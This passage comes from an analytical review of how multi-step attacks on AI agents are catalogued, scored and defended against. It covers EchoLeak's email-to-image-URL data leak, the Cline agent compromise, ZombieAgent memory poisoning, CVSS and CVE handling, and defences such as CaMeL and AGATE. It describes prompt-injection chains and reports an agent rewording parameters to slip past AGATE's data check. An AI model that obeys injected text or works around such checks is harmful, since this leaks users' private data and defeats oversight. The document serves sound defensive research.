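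Recording preconditions and effects takes only 84 entries, one for each technique. Software can then work out the combinations for a particular system. The computation stays manageable if the attacker never loses anything already gained, because the software can add each action once and ignore the different orders that lead to the same result. Real attacks don't always meet this condition, since an attacker who crashes a component may lose the use of it.

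The objection is right about lists of chains, but current taxonomies also lack some of the terms needed to describe chains. They mostly name actions and harms, whereas a rule for combining attacks also needs names for the situations in between. One entry might give "influences the answer" as the effect of prompt injection, and another might require "controls text that the page displays" before data can leave through an image. A person can see that the first may lead to the second, but software can't connect them unless both entries use the same term. To support chains, a taxonomy needs a standard set of terms for what the attacker can read, write or command after each step, and with whose authority.

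Naming a few whole chains is still useful when they occur often, as MITRE's three named chains do. An injected prompt that leaks data through an image URL may also merit a name, since it appeared in EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and the Lenovo case.

### Effort and agreement

Analysts need to fill in only five of the eight missing fields: what each step makes possible, the boundary, the authority, the delay and the owner. Software can derive the other three. If the record includes preconditions and effects, software can work out the order, because a step that needs another's effect must come later, and it can find alternative routes by looking for steps with the same effect. If the record also names each component, software can identify the steps that involve no AI.

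Each remaining judgement is another chance for coders to disagree. Suppose two coders have an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each field of each step. For a chain of five steps with eight fields each, their records would be identical with probability 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. With five fields per step, the probability is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. This assumes that the coders have already agreed on what the steps are, which the coders in *Agents of Chaos* often did not.

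A defender mainly needs to know which repairs would stop the attack, so requiring two coders to produce identical records is too strict a test. A better test would give both coders the same reports and compare which removals they think would break the chain, ignoring small differences in wording. Neither the description of the Attack Flow language nor the announcement of version 4 gives figures for how often two analysts draw the same flow.

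Some disagreement would come from gaps in the evidence. It isn't clear when Microsoft's classifiers checked the email, so one coder might put the filter before the mailbox and another might put it after the employee's question. They would then disagree about whether an improved filter could catch an email that was already in the mailbox. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Best Practices Guide* tells analysts who don't know how the attacker got in to begin with a condition stating that this is unknown. This is better than guessing, but the flow then omits the first place where a defender could have stopped the attack.

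Code scanners can give different results for a similar reason. MITRE notes that one scanner may report the primary weakness in a chain and another the resultant one. Both reports are correct, but anyone comparing their CWE numbers would see two different findings.

Links also need maintenance. A user reported on GitHub that CAPEC's website and downloadable dataset were inconsistent, such as in the links from phishing to later attacks. This is only one report, but a wrong link causes more trouble for software that builds chains than for a person reading one entry.

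Cunningham and Robbins expect software to reduce the work. Attack Flow can now draft a flow from a report in seconds, and the analyst then checks the draft against the source. A second feature suggests techniques that tend to occur together in the threat reports and detection data it learned from, and the analyst can add a suggestion as a connected action. Adding one calls for care, because a connection in Attack Flow means that one action depends on another, and two techniques can often occur together without either making the other possible. The suggestions are for ATT&CK techniques, so they may help more with E5 than with E3. The announcement gives no accuracy figures for either feature.

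### Proposals for AI systems

Gasmi and colleagues offered a rule of combination for agents in 2025. They treat an attack as a function that takes a part of the agent and the state of the system, and returns a new state. For two attacks *α* and *β* on a part *x*, starting from state *σ*₀, Gasmi and colleagues write

(*α* ∘ *β*)(*x*, *σ*₀) = *α*(*x*, *β*(*x*, *σ*₀))

The attack *β* acts first, and *α* exploits the state it leaves behind. This makes explicit that the second attack depends on the result of the first, which the NIST numbers do not show.

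Their own example, in which a prompt injection prepares for a JSON injection, doesn't quite fit the formula. The prompt injection acts on the user's prompt and the JSON injection on the tool's parameters, but the formula has room for only one part, *x*. The example's label also puts the attacks in the wrong order. Under the formula, the inner attack should come first, but they write the JSON injection inside. These mistakes are easy to correct, but software following the label would run the JSON injection first.

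The rule also doesn't specify what the state contains. The example includes a setting called "validation_enabled", but no standard list of states exists for matching one attack's effect to another's precondition. The five-node graph for longer chains ends at the agent's response to the user, so it would leave out the later step in EchoLeak, when the page loaded the image.

*Cascade* is closer to a working attack graph, because it selects attacks according to the system, the attacker's goal and what the attacker can already do. Its three levels of attacker power serve as a simple set of states, because an attacker can move from one to the next. For example, Banerjee and colleagues explain that a privileged attacker who gains access to a processor's performance counters or precise timers can move up to hardware attacks. These levels are too coarse for EchoLeak, whose attacker remained an outsider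 with no account throughout but gained influence over one answer, a change that none of the levels describes.

Neither proposal has been convincingly tested as a way to predict chains, because Gasmi and colleagues' figures for longer chains are doubtful and Banerjee and colleagues never ran their main chain as a whole. A stronger test would have the software propose chains for a system it had not seen, run each one from start to finish, and report how many worked and how many failed. It would also have to count the successful attacks that human testers found and the software missed.

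## What does the gap cost testers, defenders and those who report flaws?

Nobody has yet shown that software can reliably predict chains, but people already have to report them, test for them and defend against them. They need a description of the whole chain more for some of these jobs than for others.

### One identifier for EchoLeak

A reported flaw usually gets an identifier in the CVE register, so that vendors, customers and researchers know they mean the same one. The register counts flaws rather than attacks. In the CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, an older guide for the organisations that assign identifiers, the first test is whether each flaw can be fixed independently. Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules* quotes a 2024 version, under which products that share vulnerable code share one identifier. The current edition, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational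 Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August.

If each flaw that can be fixed separately gets its own identifier, EchoLeak could have had several, because Microsoft could repair the injection filter, the link filter and the list of permitted addresses one at a time. Microsoft assigned just one, CVE-2025-32711. This was enough for its customers, who had nothing to install because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. It is less useful to people who build other assistants and want to learn from the attack. The record in GCVE (2025) lists one product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and its one-sentence description doesn't mention the email, the link or the Teams service.

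The record for EchoLeak also has only one weakness label. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives CWE-77, command injection. The label has since changed to CWE-74, a broad class for programs that pass unsafe text to another component. CWE has a more specific entry for prompt injection, under which GCVE listed 29 flaws in November 2026, but a developer who searched by that entry would not find EchoLeak.

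### Two scores for the same attack

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker can use it and how much harm follows. FIRST, a non-profit that supports incident response teams, maintains the system. Under version 3.1, EchoLeak has one score from Microsoft and another from NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

| | Microsoft | NVD |
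|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Harm to confidentiality | High | High |
| Harm to integrity | Low | None |
| Score | 9.3 (critical) | 7.5 (high) |

Under the CVSS formula, changing only the scope would raise NVD's score to 8.6, which accounts for 1.1 of the 1.8 points between the two scores. Scope is also the choice that concerns cross-system attacks because, according to FIRST's *User Guide* (2019), it changes when a flaw in a component governed by one security authority can affect resources governed by another.

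FIRST's examples support scoring EchoLeak's scope as either changed or unchanged. An SQL injection usually leaves the scope unchanged if the web application and its database share credentials, and Copilot similarly read documents with the employee's rights. But a web application flaw that affects visitors' browsers changes the scope, and Copilot's page made the browser send out the data. The record doesn't explain either choice. If it listed the boundary crossed at each step, readers could see which crossing the scorers disagreed about.

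Version 4.0 removes this choice. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), analysts rate the harm to the vulnerable system separately from the harm to "subsequent" systems. This suits cross-system attacks better, but all the later systems share one set of ratings, so at Cline the nightly job, the npm package and the users' computers would be rated together. Version 4.0 also has a value for passive user interaction, which fits the employee's ordinary question to Copilot. Both of EchoLeak's version 3.1 scores record no user interaction.

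### How to score a chain

FIRST designed CVSS for individual flaws, but both guides include advice on chains. The analyst lists each flaw with its own score, then scores the chain using the least restrictive conditions for exploitation and the most serious impact. In FIRST's example, flaw B lets a remote attacker run code with limited effect if a user takes some action. Flaw A lets someone with a local account do serious damage, and an attacker can use B to get that local access. The table gives the CVSS 3.1 scores that follow from FIRST's ratings.

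| | Attacker's starting point | User has to act | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | Remote, no account | Yes | Low | 6.3 |
| A alone | Local account | No | High | 7.8 |
| B, then A | Remote, no account | Yes | High | 8.8 |

FIRST's wording would also let an analyst take the least restrictive value for each condition separately. The analyst would then decide that the user doesn't have to act, because A alone doesn't require it, and would score the chain 9.8. The example is right to keep the user's action as a requirement, since the attack can't begin without it. But the method doesn't make clear how to score conditions that arise later. EchoLeak, for example, began with an email that needed no action from the employee, then had to wait for a matching question.

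Scoring flaws separately can also hide a good place to stop an attack chain. In EchoLeak, the Teams service fetched outside addresses, which exposed nothing private by itself. CVSS gives a flaw with no impact a score of 0, yet removing that service from the permitted list would have stopped the automatic leak.

FIRST also allows analysts to describe a chain's preconditions in words and to attach a machine-readable list of the related CVE or CWE numbers. EchoLeak's record includes neither, so the detail is missing partly because people didn't use the options they already have. A taxonomy of chains could supply standard terms for the preconditions, but it couldn't make a vendor publish them.

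### When the steps have different owners

Microsoft could score EchoLeak as a whole because it owned every component that failed. According to an earlier edition of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, suppliers that assign CVE identifiers often do so only for products they own, develop or maintain. The likely attack chain at Cline, however, also depended on GitHub and npm. GitHub's change to its cache was harmless by itself, so a supplier that looked only for flaws in its own product could easily have missed the danger.

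Mohiuddin's chains between agents raise a similar problem. The flaws at Google and Rapid7 each have a score, but a score for one product doesn't show how a hostile task passed from one agent to the next. The dispute over whether this is just prompt injection also affects which agent's owner should make the repair.

A working group of the CVE Program has drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI systems, including prompt injection, should get identifiers. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record its view that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The board also discussed the need to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. Attacks that chain systems together make this distinction harder to draw, because a service that fetches outside addresses may be a vulnerability only when another program sends it private data.

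### What a test of one component misses

If Microsoft had tested each part of EchoLeak separately, the results might not have looked like a data leak.

| Component tested alone | Likely result | What the test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | It stops most hostile emails. | What a single missed email can do |
| Language model | It sometimes follows instructions in retrieved text. | Whether its answer can carry data out |
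| Copilot page | It loads images only from permitted addresses. | That a service at one of these addresses fetches others |
| Teams service | It fetches outside addresses, as intended. | That the page can send it private data |

A test can also end too early. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that single-turn scans can miss attacks that take effect only after a change in context, permissions, tool settings or remote content. They conclude that an evaluation must trace the complete path from the attacker's content to the privileged action. This is a literature review's recommendation, not a requirement. Many tests in benchmarks such as *RedTeamCUA* and *STAC* cover only part of that path because they start partway through the attack.

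If an attack has five steps with three variants each, testing every complete chain takes 3⁵, or 243, tests. Testing every pair of neighbouring steps takes only 4 × 3 × 3, or 36. In one of these, a tester might assume that the model already obeys the attacker and check only whether data can leave. Different teams could share such tests if they had a standard way to describe what the attacker controls at the start of each one. Testers would still need to run some complete chains, because a single EchoLeak email had to satisfy three steps at once.

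Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran into several of these problems in *AGATE* while testing a defence for agents. Before adding the defence, they tried two kinds of wording. In 46 runs that made the attack's story visible, the agents carried out the attack 12 times and refused 24 times. In 52 runs with routine wording and the attack built into the files, the agents carried it out 23 times and refused nine times. The two sets used different scenarios and methods of judging, so the wording may not explain all of the difference. Still, a test of openly hostile requests may mostly measure how often the model refuses.

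Their logs also show why a tester has to look beyond the tool call. In one case, an agent called the expected messaging tool to send a legitimate message to the right person, so a tester who counted calls would have recorded a false success. In another, an effect appeared about 25 seconds after a tool had finished, and the log had no event for it. A tester who stopped watching when the tool finished would have missed it.

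Blocking one attack route can also shift attacks to another. After a restriction on what the agent could execute in an OpenClaw deployment, the number of chains that took effect through reading rose from three to eight. Zhang and colleagues didn't track the same attacks before and after, so the increase doesn't show that any particular attack moved. It is still a good reason to repeat the whole test after a repair.

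### Limits on dangerous combinations

A defender can block a combination without knowing which attack will use it. Willison's "lethal trifecta" works like this, because removing the private data, the hostile text or the way out prevents the leak. Meta turned a similar idea into a limit in October 2025 with its Rule of Two. An agent working without human supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

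- it processes untrusted input
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside

Meta's Rule of Two covers more kinds of harm than the trifecta. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant delete rows from a database, the trifecta doesn't apply because no data leaves, but the Rule of Two does because the assistant can make changes.

Both rules depend on an accurate account of what the agent can reach. A reviewer who considered only the job of Cline's triage agent might have counted two properties, untrusted input and the ability to run commands, and approved the agent. Finding the third would have required tracing the shared cache to the publishing credentials. The account also has to cover what persists between sessions. In ZombieAgent, the hostile rules were already in ChatGPT's memory when a new conversation began, so a reviewer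 would have to count the memory as untrusted input.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, which uses a form of information-flow control. CaMeL tracks each piece of data instead of counting an agent's properties. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values such as an address or a date from untrusted text. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks this before a tool runs.

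Hostile text can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never reads that text. The text can still supply a false value, though, and someone has to write the rules for where each kind of data may go. The design also works better when the user's request determines the steps than when the user asks the agent to do whatever an email says.

### AGATE's two questions

Zhang and colleagues describe a task whose steps all look routine. A written procedure tells an agent to read a "deployment check" value from a file and put it in a DNS record, part of the public directory that translates internet names into addresses. The value is actually a server credential, so whoever controls the domain can then read it. AGATE sits between the agent and its tools to catch such combinations. It checks both who authorised an action and where its data came from, and it decides by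 fixed rules, without a language model.

Authorization must come from the operator's settings or from an approval the user gives through the host program. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses, and it covers only the exact request the user approved. Text in a document can't grant permission, even if it claims that the user has already agreed. This resembles the capabilities Hardy wanted for his compiler, because the right to act is tied to a particular request rather than to the agent's general powers.

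For the data check, AGATE stores fingerprints of text the agent has read, along with file locations. When a request would cross a protected boundary, AGATE looks for matches in the parts of the request that carry data, then applies the operator's rule for that source and destination. This check applies even when the agent has permission to use the tool. AGATE also blocks six known patterns of dangerous action and asks for new approval when the agent repeats an operation on the same target.

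The researchers assembled 153 attack-chain records: 76 from incidents and studies, 49 from the tests of wording, and 28 from tests of further candidate attacks. Each record shows only that an agent either carried out the attack or refused it, so the total is not a count of attacks that succeeded or that AGATE stopped. Some of the attacks have just one step.

The researchers tested AGATE's own decisions separately, using synthetic data and simulated business tools. They ran 12 of the test scenarios with three versions of the operator's list of permitted tools.

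| Permitted tools | Authorization denials | Data denials |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 5 | 23 |
| A minimal list for each scenario | 5 | 16 |
| None | 11 | 8 |

In one scenario, the agent is told to issue refunds if it has standing permission, and a file contains a false claim that the user has granted it. When the list of tools was empty, AGATE denied the refund. A broad list already permits the refund tool, so only the data check can stop the request. The table counts denials, and one attack may cause several, so it doesn't show which list gives the best protection.

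The researchers saw a weakness in the data check during a mailbox task. AGATE blocked a request because of the source of its data, but the agent then rewrote the parameters, and a later request reached the simulated tool for permanent deletion. Matching copied text can fail when an agent rewords or translates it, even if the action stays the same.

The check also interfered with harmless work. It produced eight denials across six of 11 ordinary file-processing scenarios. Five came from legitimate reuse of text, two from mistaken matches on file names, and one from correctly applying the operator's rule. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many tasks failed as a result, so six of 11 is not a failure rate. But office workers routinely copy text from one file to another, and a defence that often blocks this will annoy them.

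The study can't show how many attacks AGATE prevents. AGATE could block requests on one platform but only record its findings on another, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of blocking from other differences. The researchers explain how the data check could have caught the credential in the DNS attack, but they ran that attack without AGATE.

Zhang and colleagues also set a goal they call "decomposition invariance", which is especially important for chains. A defence should reach the same verdict on attacks with the same harmful effect, no matter how the attacker divides them into steps. They say they have not established this. To test it, they would need to vary the number and placement of the steps while keeping the policy and the harm the same.

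### Would a taxonomy of chains have helped?

Admittedly, researchers built all these defences without a taxonomy of chains. The Rule of Two needs only three properties, CaMeL tracks data whatever the attack is called, and AGATE has nine overlapping categories of harm but no catalogue of sequences. Working without one is partly an advantage, because a rule against private data leaving can cover a route that nobody has listed.

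A description of chains would have been more useful for deciding where to put the checks. CaMeL and AGATE mainly control tool calls, but EchoLeak's data left when the page displayed an answer. Either defence could miss that route unless its operator also treated displaying an answer as a way to send data. This omission would be easier to notice if a catalogue listed control over displayed text as a possible step in a leak. Such a catalogue would also give Zhang and colleagues equivalent chains for their invariance test, though it would not fix the problem with rewritten text.

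Defenders also need to know which step each safeguard covers, but researchers do not describe this consistently. *Agents of Chaos* found strong coverage in only 32 of 278 assessed attack–safeguard pairs, and two coders agreed on which part of the system a safeguard protects in only 40.91% of the 154 cases they could compare. As a result, a company could buy two products to protect different steps and find that both protect the same one.

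The clearest practical benefit may come after an attack. Truong-Le and colleagues found 452 safeguards in the literature, but only two concern recovery and 14 concern repairing compromised parts. Cline removed its agent quickly but left the stolen token active. A list of what the attacker might have gained at each step would have included that token, and Cline could have checked whether it still worked.
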